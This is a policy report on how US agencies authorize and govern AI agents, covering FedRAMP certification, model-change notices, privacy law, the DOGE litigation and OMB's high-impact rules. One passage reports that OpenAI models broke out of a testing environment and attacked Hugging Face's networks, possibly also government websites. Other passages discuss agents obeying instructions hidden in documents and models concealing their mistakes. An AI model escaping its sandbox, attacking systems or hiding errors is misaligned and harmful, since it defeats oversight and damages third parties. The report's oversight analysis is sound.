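Suppose the authorizing official for Version A wants the results of the vendor's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The official especially wants to know how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document. NIST's framework allows an authorizing official to ask for further evidence. But FedRAMP doesn't require alignment results from the vendor, so the agency head or a delegate must approve before the official can make them a condition of using the service.

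Whether the prohibition covers this kind of evidence is debatable. Its heading refers to "security requirements", and the faithfulness of a summary is arguably a question of quality. But the rule itself refers to any additional information or materials, so a cautious agency lawyer would probably advise getting the delegate's approval. The rule doesn't define "demonstrable need", but an agency could reasonably argue that it has one for an agent that reads untrusted letters alongside tax records, since the certification package has no required evidence on the point.

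The prohibition also leaves the agency free to do its own testing. It can run the model on a few hundred old letters, with the names changed and hidden instructions added to some of them, and count the errors. It can also read whatever the developer has published. But neither step readily gives the agency evidence that only the developer has, such as records of how the model behaved during training or in internal use.

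#### The case for the rule

FedRAMP exists to save agencies money, effort and time, according to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*. Extra demands from each agency would soon use up those savings. With invented numbers, a vendor that spent 300 hours answering each of 24 large agencies would spend 7,200 hours, compared with 300 for a single shared assessment. A company the size of OpenAI could handle the extra work, but a small one might decide not to sell to the government. Agencies would have fewer products to choose from, and they might learn very little from the extra answers. Vendors with Class C or D certifications already share security information that they typically would not give private customers.

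The argument for sharing one certification is strong where the answer is the same for every customer. For example, 24 agencies would learn nothing more about a service's encryption by each repeating the same check. The argument is weaker where the answer depends on an agency's own instructions, tools and records. Whether an agent summarises tax letters faithfully depends mostly on these, so the tax agency still has to test it.

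Some alignment evidence, though, applies to every customer. If a model tends to conceal its mistakes, every agency that uses it has the same problem. The efficiency argument supports having FedRAMP collect such evidence once and share it. But under the current rules FedRAMP doesn't require this evidence, and an agency needs special approval to require it.

Individual officials also have an incentive to ask for less. Auditors have criticised agencies for keeping older processes or failing to adopt FedRAMP's properly, and an official who demands extra material without approval risks a similar finding. No FedRAMP rule requires officials to ask how the model behaves.

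### How the rules treat a change of model

A certification covers a service, and the models inside an AI service change every few months. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) applies only to "significant" changes, which FedRAMP defines much as NIST does, and the vendor decides how to handle each one under its rules. The vendor first checks whether the change would move the service to a different class, which would require a new assessment. If it wouldn't, the vendor puts it into one of three categories.

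| Category | An example from the rules | What the vendor must tell agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | A notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way | Notices at least 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and after verification |

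A new model in an existing service is therefore normally an adaptive change, and agencies may learn of it two weeks after it arrives. The vendor's notice must describe the change, the reason for it, its effect on customers and any new risks the vendor has identified, and must include an analysis of the business or security impact. It doesn't have to include any test of the new model's behaviour. Under the previous rule, the vendor had to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

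The example refers to adding a model. It is less clear how a vendor should classify replacing a model with an updated version under the same name. The vendor might call this an adaptive change or a normal improvement in the routine category, and in the second case agencies would get no notice. The vendor must keep a record of its reasoning, but FedRAMP sees the record only if it asks.

Version A handles 800 cases a day for the tax agency, so it would process 8,000 cases in the ten business days before the notice was due. If the new model made errors in 2% of cases and the old one in 1%, 80 more taxpayers would have a bad summary in their files by then.

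One reason FedRAMP does not require approval in advance is that M-24-15 calls for a process in which vendors can update their products without waiting for the government, provided the government has enough information to keep its confidence in them. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) also argues that notification reduces the burden on agencies and gives them new capabilities without undue delay. These include security improvements, and a newer model may well resist prompt injection better than the one it replaces.

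The drawback is that the authorizing official takes on more responsibility. In the pilot version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, officials who authorize a certified service "are expected to account for the risk" that the vendor will change it. So the official who signs the ATO for Version A also accepts the risk of later models, including some the developer hasn't trained yet.

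#### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are a real example. OpenAI had obtained a 20x certification at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface in April 2026. The most powerful model named in its announcement was GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also said it would keep adding features through the change-notification process.

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June. The Trump administration had pushed for a staggered release, with access initially limited to government-approved organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted these restrictions after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models. The public release followed on 9 July.

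Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise got the models one day later, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The existing certification, which OpenAI had obtained less than three months earlier, covered the models and allowed agencies to use them with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. By late July, several of the models were available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

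News of the government release reached the public in August and drew attention because of an attack. A combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the family, had broken out of a testing environment and carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov/FCW describes the release as coming weeks after the attack but doesn't date the attack. Federal customers had access from 10 July, so it isn't certain that the attack came first. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models might also have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

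On 23 July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told a conference that companies with that approach to information security did not belong in the federal marketplace. ChatGPT still had its certification in November.

The attack is limited evidence about the risk to agencies, because the models were in a testing environment, probably with tools and settings that a health department employee using ChatGPT doesn't have. The attack is more relevant to an agency that plans to connect the same model to a database, because that agency is relying on the model to stay within its limits, or on other software to stop it if it doesn't. Under the adaptive category, the vendor would decide whether an incident like this counted as a new risk that it had to mention in its notice.

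Public reports don't show which category OpenAI chose for GPT-5.6. It most likely chose adaptive, because both the pilot rules and the final ones give adding models to an approved service as an example of an adaptive change. If OpenAI had treated the release as transformative, it would have had to notify agencies in late May to keep the same schedule, about a month before it showed the models to its first partners. Or it could have given notice in late June and made agencies wait until August. By then the attack was public, and an authorizing official could have considered it.

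The government tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, which is more scrutiny than most software receives. But the tests were part of a negotiation over who could have the model, and the change rules don't require anyone to send the results to the officials who had authorized ChatGPT for their agencies.

New features may matter as much as new models. In October 2026 OpenAI listed Work mode as "coming soon" for its government customers. By late November the government version of its desktop software included Work mode, the coding tool Codex and automations. A feature that lets a model act on an agency's files in a new way would fit the example of a transformative change, and agencies would get six weeks' warning if the vendor put it in that category, which is also the vendor's choice.

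An agency can delay a model change to some extent. If its software calls a fixed version by name, a newer version has no effect until the agency switches, and the authorizing official can make that switch conditional on the agency's own tests. In October OpenAI offered government customers fixed versions but not legacy models. An agency that relies on a fixed version therefore has to finish testing the replacement before the vendor withdraws the old one.

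## Privacy law and data minimisation

An agency may break the law by using an AI agent that has passed every security check, because privacy law limits which records the agency may use and for what purpose, even if no outsider sees them. Under the main principle, data minimisation, an agency may collect or use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. European law applies this principle to almost every use of personal data. The United States has no equivalent general rule, so an American agency has to combine requirements from the Privacy Act of 1974, the tax code and a 2002 law on government technology.

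### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act covers any "system of records", meaning a group of records that a federal agency searches by name, Social Security number or another personal identifier. The Act protects US citizens and permanent residents. Five of its rules matter for an AI agent.

| Rule | What the Act requires | Where an agent might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The agency keeps only information "relevant and necessary" to a purpose set by statute or executive order | The agent saves notes about a taxpayer's divorce |
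| Need | Within the agency, a record goes only to staff who "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties" | A caseworker asks the agent about somebody else's case |
| Routine use | An outsider may receive a record if the agency has published that use and it is compatible with the reason for collecting the record | A vendor's cloud processes the records |
| Public notice | The agency describes each system of records in the Federal Register | Staff start searching the agent's logs by Social Security number, which may make the logs a new system of records |
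| Matching | The agency signs a written agreement before computers compare certain sets of records, for instance to check who is eligible for a benefit | The agent checks benefit claims against another agency's payroll data |

An agency satisfies the relevance rule so long as the information is relevant and necessary to one of its lawful purposes, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974, 2004 Edition* (2004). The rule governs what the agency keeps, not how much of it anyone opens. A tax agency has good reason to hold every return in the country, and the relevance rule does not stop an AI agent from reading them all. The need rule comes closest to preventing this.

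Routine uses are a possible loophole. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts warned that agencies could rely on them to use data with AI much more broadly than intended. Agencies and the Office of Management and Budget have a lot of discretion over what qualifies. The public can comment after a notice appears in the Federal Register, but few people read it.

The matching rule offers the most protection to the person concerned. Before an agency cuts a benefit because of a match, it normally has to verify the information independently, tell the person and allow time for a reply. But Congress exempted matching for tax administration, so the rule wouldn't cover the hypothetical tax agent. It is also unclear how the rule applies to an agent that looks up one benefit claimant at a time, because Congress had bulk comparisons of whole files in mind. An agent that makes 800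 separate look-ups a day achieves much the same thing, so a cautious agency would sign the matching agreement.

### Section 6103 and tax records

Tax records have stricter protection under section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, which makes returns and "return information" confidential unless the taxpayer consents or a specific exception applies. Return information includes almost anything the IRS records about a person's tax affairs, so the protection also covers an agent's summary of a case and any notes or logs that repeat its contents.

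Treasury staff may see federal tax information when their official duties require it for tax administration. Contractors may receive it only as far as necessary for services such as processing or storage, also for tax administration. Other agencies need their own exception. *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, gives exceptions for state tax collection, Social Security benefits and student aid as examples.

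An agency that receives tax data under most of these exceptions must store it securely, limit access to people whose duties require it, keep records of its requests, and return or destroy the data afterwards. The IRS checks compliance through safeguard reviews, but according to GAO it has authority to inspect recipients only in some circumstances. GAO also found that in fiscal year 2021, only 66 percent of about 14,000 IRS contractors completed their assigned training on insider threats.

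Automated legal checks can be unreliable, as a recent case shows. In 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people under criminal investigation. The law required ICE to supply a name and address for each person it asked about, so the IRS had to match ICE's details to its own records before releasing anything. TIGTA (2026) examined the automated process that the IRS built for this. According to the extract in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026), the process could not match records accurately and consistently, and ICE had not met certain safeguarding standards before the agreement was signed.

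The IRS released about 47,000 addresses. FedScoop reports that a federal judge later said the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", or in roughly nine cases out of ten. The software also wrongly withheld some addresses because of slight differences in spelling. An agent might handle inconsistent spelling better than fixed matching rules. But it would apply a legal test each time it decided that two records belonged to the same person, so somebody should measure its error rate before it releases anything.

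### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. The assessment describes what information the system collects and why, how the agency will use and protect it, and who will receive it. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment, and the agency normally publishes it.

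Nobody outside the agency has to approve the assessment. It is useful mainly because staff must write down what they plan to do, so auditors, journalists and judges can compare the plan with what happens later. That only works if the description is specific. "The system uses AI to help staff process correspondence" would accurately describe the invented tax agent, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the agent opened one taxpayer's file or everyone's.

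The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with ten privacy challenges that GAO's panel of 12 experts had identified. The guidance fully addressed two, the skills of federal staff and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place, and partly addressed the other eight. For example, OMB does not explain how to conduct a privacy impact assessment for a system that uses AI, how to keep sensitive data separate within one, or how to test a model without exposing the sensitive data used in the test. GAO made two recommendations, and OMB provided no comments.

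GAO compared guidance with a list from its own panel, so its count doesn't show that any agency has mishandled records. Agencies do seem to want the help, though. In an earlier GAO review, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said it was hard to apply privacy requirements to new technologies, including AI.

### The European and British rules

The data minimisation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. "Processing" includes retrieving and consulting data by automated means, so an agent's query counts even if no person sees the result. A separate rule, purpose limitation, requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them.

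The GDPR also requires organisations to design systems that, by default, process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. An agency would have trouble defending a default that gave an agent's account access to every taxpayer's file and relied on written instructions to keep it to the right one. When processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation must assess its necessity and risks beforehand. If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator, which can prohibit the processing. American agencies don't face an equivalent outside check on their assessments.

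Regulators enforce data minimisation against tax authorities. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined the national tax administration €2.75 million, partly for keeping and using data it didn't need about benefit applicants' dual nationality. By then the misuse had gone on for years. An agency can also weaken the minimisation rule by describing its purpose broadly, since almost any record could be necessary for "combating fraud".

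The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main principles when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some details but left in place the minimisation principle and the duty to carry out impact assessments. It added a list of new uses that the law treats as compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected. The list includes assessing or collecting tax and detecting crime, so a British agency will find it easier to justify reusing another body's data for these purposes, though it still has to limit the data to what is necessary.

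The Act also allows more decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain human review. The rules remain tighter for sensitive data such as health records. Version B of the invented agent, which places holds on refunds, would probably need these safeguards in Britain.

### The DOGE cases

The main recent lawsuits testing the American need rule have concerned access by human staff rather than software. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernise government technology, and its staff soon sought broad access to agency databases. Unions and advocacy groups sued, relying largely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, because the Privacy Act offers victims of wrongful disclosure little except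 damages.

#### Social Security records

The government said that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration were looking for fraud, waste and abuse. A former acting chief of staff said the agency's analysts usually started such reviews with anonymised data and got access to named records only for files that looked suspicious.

In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland ordered the agency to impose similar limits. DOGE staff could see anonymised data after the usual training and background checks. To see particular named records, they had to explain in writing why they needed them.

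The Supreme Court suspended the order on 6 June 2025 in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*. The majority's short ruling allowed the DOGE team to have the records "in order for those members to do their work". It applied the general test for suspending a lower court's order and did not discuss what counts as a need. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the government had never shown why it required such broad access, or why it couldn't wait.

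Some of the government's evidence turned out to be wrong, and in January 2026 it conceded that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed sensitive data, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). The full Fourth Circuit appeals court nevertheless cancelled the Maryland judge's order on 10 April 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026) show that the court's reason was again timing. The plaintiffs had not justified a temporary order, because money damages or a permanent order might still remedy the harm at the end of the case. The case continues, and Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the Maryland judge refused to rescind her order allowing the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether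 DOGE had ignored her earlier limits.

The appeals court held that people can sue over unauthorised access to their records without showing that anyone misused the data, and compared such access to going through someone's wallet. A taxpayer might likewise argue that an agent caused harm just by opening the wrong file. A court would then have to decide whether software can intrude on a person's privacy if no human sees what it read.

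#### Personnel records

The clearest ruling on need came on 20 October 2026, in a case about the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing records without a valid exception and by failing to protect their security and confidentiality (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). Trujillo is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs.

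The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave 20 people administrator-level permissions without the required privacy training and without applying least privilege, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). The government said they needed access to modernise OPM's systems. Judge Cote found that earlier modernisation projects hadn't needed personal data, and she found no evidence connecting the access to modernisation work.

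The government mainly argued that the case was moot. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports its arguments that the remaining DOGE staff had lost access, that the temporary DOGE organisation had ended in July and that OPM had adopted new procedures. Judge Cote thought the conduct could recur, and noted that OPM's improvements tended to coincide with deadlines in the lawsuit. She has not yet decided on a remedy. EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) requests an order that would stop OPM from giving records to employees on the basis of a "need to be prepared" for future events. That restriction would be awkward for AI agents, because an agency that connects one to a database will usually want it to have standing access for future cases.

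#### The other cases

The government has done better in other cases, though none of these cases has settled what counts as a need. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that the government won a case about the Treasury's payment system in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified a "final agency action" that the court could review. A Fourth Circuit panel cancelled a temporary order that covered the Education Department, the Treasury and OPM. The court declined to rehear that case in spring 2026, according to *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (Mealey's, 2026).

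A case about the Labor Department, the health department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau remains open. The judge refused to rule for either side because the two sides disagree about basic facts, including whether the DOGE staff were employees of those agencies (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*). Their employment status matters because the need rule covers only an agency's own officers and employees. The government argued in a September 2025 brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, that DOGE team members were agency employees and needed to use the record systems to do their jobs.

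That argument has some force for engineers, since it is hard to repair a database without administrator access. Cote's ruling suggests that an agency has to justify access by the particular work it is needed for, rather than by a general goal such as modernisation. But the ruling comes from a single trial court, and the government may appeal.

### Whose need counts when software reads the file?

An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so it cannot have its own need for a record under the Privacy Act. The lawfulness of its access therefore depends on whose need the agency can cite.

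An agent's access to records could depend on the duties of the employee who uses it. The agent would be treated as a tool, like a search screen, and could open whatever the caseworker needs for the case. This works well if a caseworker starts each task, but less well if the agent prepares 800 summaries overnight and a manager assigns them in the morning, because no caseworker had a duty involving those files when the agent read them. The agency could easily solve this by assigning the cases first.

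The Act refers to the needs and duties of "officers and employees", which makes it difficult for an agency to rely on its own need instead. An agency might argue, for example, that because it has a legal duty to detect false refund claims, an AI agent that helps it do so may read whatever records help. But if an agency's general mission were enough, the need rule would restrict hardly anything, and OPM could have justified DOGE's access in the same way.

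Arguably, an agency does not have to show that an AI agent needs the records it reads. The Privacy Act restricts disclosure "to any person, or to another agency", and a model is not a person. If the model runs on the agency's own machines, arguably nothing is disclosed until a summary reaches an employee. This reading is plausible, and it would allow an agent to read the entire database as long as its summaries were narrow. The agency would still have to keep the records secure. Section 6103 might also apply when an agent reads tax records, because it restricts "inspection" as well as disclosure and defines inspection as any examination. Congress presumably had people in mind when it wrote that definition, but the wording is not limited to them.

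Using a vendor's cloud changes the analysis because the vendor, a legal person, receives the records. The Privacy Act treats contractors who run a system of records as agency employees for its criminal penalties, but it doesn't say that they count as employees under the rule allowing disclosure to employees who need a record for their duties. Some courts have allowed disclosures to contractors who were doing an employee's work. It is safer for an agency to publish a routine use that covers the vendor. For tax data, the contract must also fit the section 6103 exception, so the vendor may use the records only for the tax work it was hired to do.

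Until a court decides, the safest course is for an agency to give the agent only the access that an identified employee needs for an assigned case, and to justify the vendor's access separately. An agency that does this will have a strong legal position under any of these readings. The question is easier for European agencies. Under the GDPR, the agency is responsible for the processing, its vendor may act only on the agency's documented instructions, and each use of the data must be necessary, whether a person or an AI agent reads it.

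### The policy of joining records together

While judges were considering these limits, the White House was pushing agencies to share more data. Executive Order 14243, which President Trump signed on 20 March 2025, aims to eliminate "information silos". It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", to authorise the sharing and consolidation of those records within and between agencies, and to rescind or modify guidance that hinders sharing.

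The rationale for linking government databases is that separate records make fraud easy. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Elon Musk, who led DOGE, as saying that the biggest vulnerability for fraud is that government databases "don't talk to each other". He has a point, because a benefits office that can't see wage records has to take a claimant's word about income, and an agency that doesn't hear about a death may keep paying the dead person's pension for years.

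The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it doesn't override the Privacy Act or section 6103. It has the most influence where the law leaves room for judgement, such as whether a new routine use is compatible with the records' original purpose. An official who reads the compatibility rule narrowly is now going against the president's stated policy.

The main objection to pooling records is that a single stolen password or badly configured account could expose a person's tax, health and employment records together. Policy experts cited by Rogelberg also worry about how much power the pooled records would give the government over individuals.

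Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of fraud the government is looking for. To check whether a particular claimant has undeclared wages, the benefits office can send the tax agency a name and get back a yes or no, without either agency handing over its database. This approach fails for fraud that nobody has thought to ask about. An analyst with pooled data might notice that 300 unrelated claims all lead to one bank account, and an AI agent could search for such patterns much faster. The old Social Security procedure is a reasonable compromise because the search for patterns can usually begin with anonymised data.

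Courts have also begun to examine pooled systems. In September 2026, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, a divided D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a ruling against the government over SAVE, a Homeland Security system that checks immigration and citizenship status. The order is limited as a precedent because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act too late. The appeal is still pending.

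### Turning minimisation into checks

None of these laws lists settings for an AI agent, so the agency has to write its own list. A reasonable list for Version A, working on a suspected case of identity theft, might be as follows.

| Question | Answer for Version A |
|---|---|
| Which tables? | Identity and address history, the return, income reports, earlier correspondence and refund status |
| Which rows? | Those of the taxpayer in the assigned case, for the flagged year and the year before |
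| Which fields? | Names, addresses, employers and amounts, but not medical deductions, charitable gifts or children's Social Security numbers |
| What enters the model's context (the text it works from)? | The taxpayer's reply and the selected fields, with most digits of tax and bank numbers masked |
| What stays in the logs? | The case number, the time, the account and the fields opened, but not their contents |
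| What does the agent remember afterwards? | Nothing, so that one taxpayer's details can't turn up in another's summary |
| What does the vendor keep? | Nothing after it returns the answer, or an encrypted copy for a short fixed period |
| May anyone train a model on the data? | No |

Limiting which rows the agent can read reduces its access the most. If the agency holds records on 150 million taxpayers and the agent handles 800 cases a day, it needs the records of only about one taxpayer in 190,000 each day. Database software can restrict the agent to those records.

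Some fields can stay out of the model's context altogether. For example, ordinary software can check whether a refund is going to a new bank account by comparing the account number with the one on file, and give the model only "same" or "different". This matters more for an agent than for a search screen, because an agent typically sends its accumulated context back to the model at each step. If it retrieves an account number in the second step of a 20-step task, it may send that number to the vendor's servers 18 more times.

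The taxpayer's reply is harder to limit. People who are anxious about a refund send whatever they think might help, including divorce papers and hospital bills, and the agency can't know what they sent until a person or software reads it. Masking software can remove numbers with a recognisable format, but it won't reliably remove a paragraph about an illness.

Detailed logs conflict with data minimisation. Security staff want a full record of what the agent saw, and a taxpayer who challenges a decision may need the summary that the caseworker relied on. But with a million look-ups a year, logs that copied every result would gradually become a second tax database, probably with weaker protection than the original. A workable approach is to keep the summary in the taxpayer's case file, under the same rules as the rest of the file, and to store only references to the records in the technical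 log.

The ban on training needs to be in the contract. An OMB purchasing memorandum from April 2025 already directs agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. For tax data the agency should not give that consent, since improving a commercial product is not tax administration. The agency can test the limits on its own database directly, but to check a vendor's servers it has to rely on the contract, the certification documents and any audit rights it has negotiated.

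GAO's experts noted that removing data to protect privacy can make a model perform noticeably worse. Suppose the agency removed the agent's access to the table of earlier correspondence, and the share of bad summaries rose from 1 percent to 1.5 percent because the agent no longer knew what the taxpayer had already explained. That would mean 1,000 more bad summaries a year. The agency can test the agent with and without each table and keep only the tables that improve its summaries. The results would also give the agency good evidence that the remaining data is necessary, which most agencies could not show for the data their human staff use.

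### Keeping track of where the data goes

All of this assumes that an agency knows who receives its records. In June 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the IRS could not readily produce a list of recipients. The auditors identified 1,124 agreements to share tax data with outside organisations. Most are with state and local governments, and the oldest dates from 1977. The number of recipients may differ, because one organisation can have several agreements.

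The IRS privacy office had 1,094 of the agreements in its library. The other 30 were missing. Other parts of the IRS had made them, even though internal rules required those offices to involve the privacy office. The auditors also learned of 27 contracts that gave private companies tax data for jobs such as scanning documents. The IRS's cybersecurity staff knew about those contractors and were responsible for assessing their security, but the procurement office, which awards the contracts, had no way to identify which ones involved tax data.

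A missing entry doesn't prove that a disclosure was illegal, and 97 percent of the known agreements were in the library. But that figure covers only the agreements the auditors found, and they relied on the IRS units that answered their request. The IRS agreed to add a marker in its contract system to every contract that involves sharing tax data. If Version A's model ran in a vendor's cloud, the vendor's contract would need that marker.

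## Rules for approving a particular use of AI

US agencies have had to review each use of AI separately since the spring of 2025, when OMB issued M-25-21. The full title of this memorandum is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An agency can run the same model on the same servers, under the same authorization to operate (ATO), to draft meeting notes and to recommend which refunds to stop, but the second use can harm people in ways the first can't. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so it may not cover some AI agents used for security clearances.

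Accepting the risk of a use doesn't replace the ATO, and the person who accepts the risk may not be the one who grants the ATO. OMB wants trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, preferably those responsible for the programme's results. For the invented tax agent, that might be the head of fraud casework.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one use of AI. The IRS built a tool to pick tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later used it to pick returns that looked non-compliant. The IRS listed all of this as a single use. GAO thought each use should have its own entry because each affects different taxpayers and carries its own risks. The IRS disagreed, arguing that the uses share a similar goal. Under the IRS's approach, an agency could extend an approved agent to new groups of people without a new entry.

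M-25-21 has no special rules for AI agents, though its definition of AI covers systems with any degree of autonomy. OMB's December 2025 memorandum on buying language models doesn't add any. An agency therefore classifies an agent by the same test it uses for a fraud-scoring model.

### The high-impact test

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to jobs, housing and critical government services. OMB doesn't define "principal basis", but the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one.

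OMB also lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include deciding who gets a benefit, detecting attempted fraud against government services, hiring and firing federal staff, and assessing the risk that individuals pose in law enforcement. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must normally publish a summary.

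OMB says a use of AI can be high-impact even if a person approves each decision. Under a footnote in the memorandum, AI can be part of a process in one of the categories presumed to be high-impact and still not be high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. OMB recognises elsewhere in the memorandum that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but the extra safeguards apply only when its output is a principal basis for that decision.

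### What a high-impact use requires

There are seven minimum practices. The right-hand column applies them to the tax agent.

| Practice | What OMB requires | What the tax agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | Run the agent on old cases and count the honest filers it would have delayed |
| Impact assessment | A written account of the purpose, data, costs and effects on people, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Set the staff time saved against the harm from wrong holds |
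| Monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Track how many holds employees later lift |
| Training | Regular training specific to the system | Show caseworkers what the agent tends to leave out |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Make each hold expire unless an employee renews it |
| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Tell the filer about the hold and let a person reconsider it |
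| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Put a contact address on the letter about the hold |

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the AI. The assessment also refers to the privacy impact assessment where one is relevant.

Unlike the standard ATO file and the FedRAMP indicators, these practices require a test of what the AI does. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, for instance by querying the service and studying its answers. But OMB sets no pass mark and lets the agency choose the test cases, so an agency could test the agent on 500 honest letters and none with hidden instructions.

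The agency must also plan to reassess the use after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. That should cover some model updates that a vendor treats as minor under FedRAMP's rules. But the agency may have to rerun its tests to find out whether the old results are still accurate.

#### Waivers, pilots and the deadline

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. IRS policy allows only the chief AI officer of the Treasury, its parent department, to grant waivers.

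Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't say how large or long a pilot may be. A 90-day pilot of the tax agent would cover 72,000 taxpayers if it handled 800 cases every day. The agency probably couldn't let suspected fraudsters opt out.

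Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

### Classifying the two versions of the tax agent

Version B is high-impact because it can place a hold on a refund itself, before any employee has looked at the case. It also falls within the fraud-detection category of uses presumed to be high-impact, if a refund counts as a government service. An agency might dispute that it does, but a refund can be a large part of a low-income family's income for the year, so the effect of a hold is plainly material.

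The IRS's own policy also bars staff from using generative AI output in government business without "direct human review" to confirm that it is accurate. Version B places holds by itself, so it would break that rule even if the agency had completed all seven practices.

Version A, which only prepares a summary, is harder to classify. It probably falls within the same category of uses presumed to be high-impact, since it helps decide whether a return is fraudulent. The agency can rebut the presumption if the employee reads the taxpayer's letter and enclosures, checks the relevant records and gives reasons based on them. If the employee reads only the summary and clicks "continue hold", the summary is a principal basis for the decision and the use is high-impact.

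The software and its permissions are identical in both situations, so the classification depends largely on staffing. Checking each case for ten minutes takes about 19 full-time employees. If the agency assigned only four, each working seven hours a day, they would have about two minutes per case, which isn't enough to read a lease, a utility bill and an employer's letter. If an official classified Version A based on the 19-person plan, a round of staff cuts would make that classification wrong, even though the agent hadn't changed.

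The IRS has tried to cover some tools that influence decisions indirectly. Its policy adds a sixteenth presumed category, for AI that "informs or influences" whether the agency audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return it examines. This is wider than OMB's wording. But the final determination uses OMB's definition, so the official in charge can still argue that a tool that influences audits isn't a principal basis for them. A team of specialists reviews that argument, and an IRS board makes the final decision.

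### OPM's reading of "principal basis"

The most detailed official interpretation concerns hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) advised agencies that many common uses are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, summarising applications, checking files before a job offer and analysing completed hiring. OPM thinks even scoring and ranking candidates is typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the approved criteria and the applicant's own answers.

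OPM wanted agencies to move faster. In its memorandum *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM wrote that hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average and that agencies had been too cautious in applying the high-impact standard. The memorandum gives OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency still has to make its own determination.

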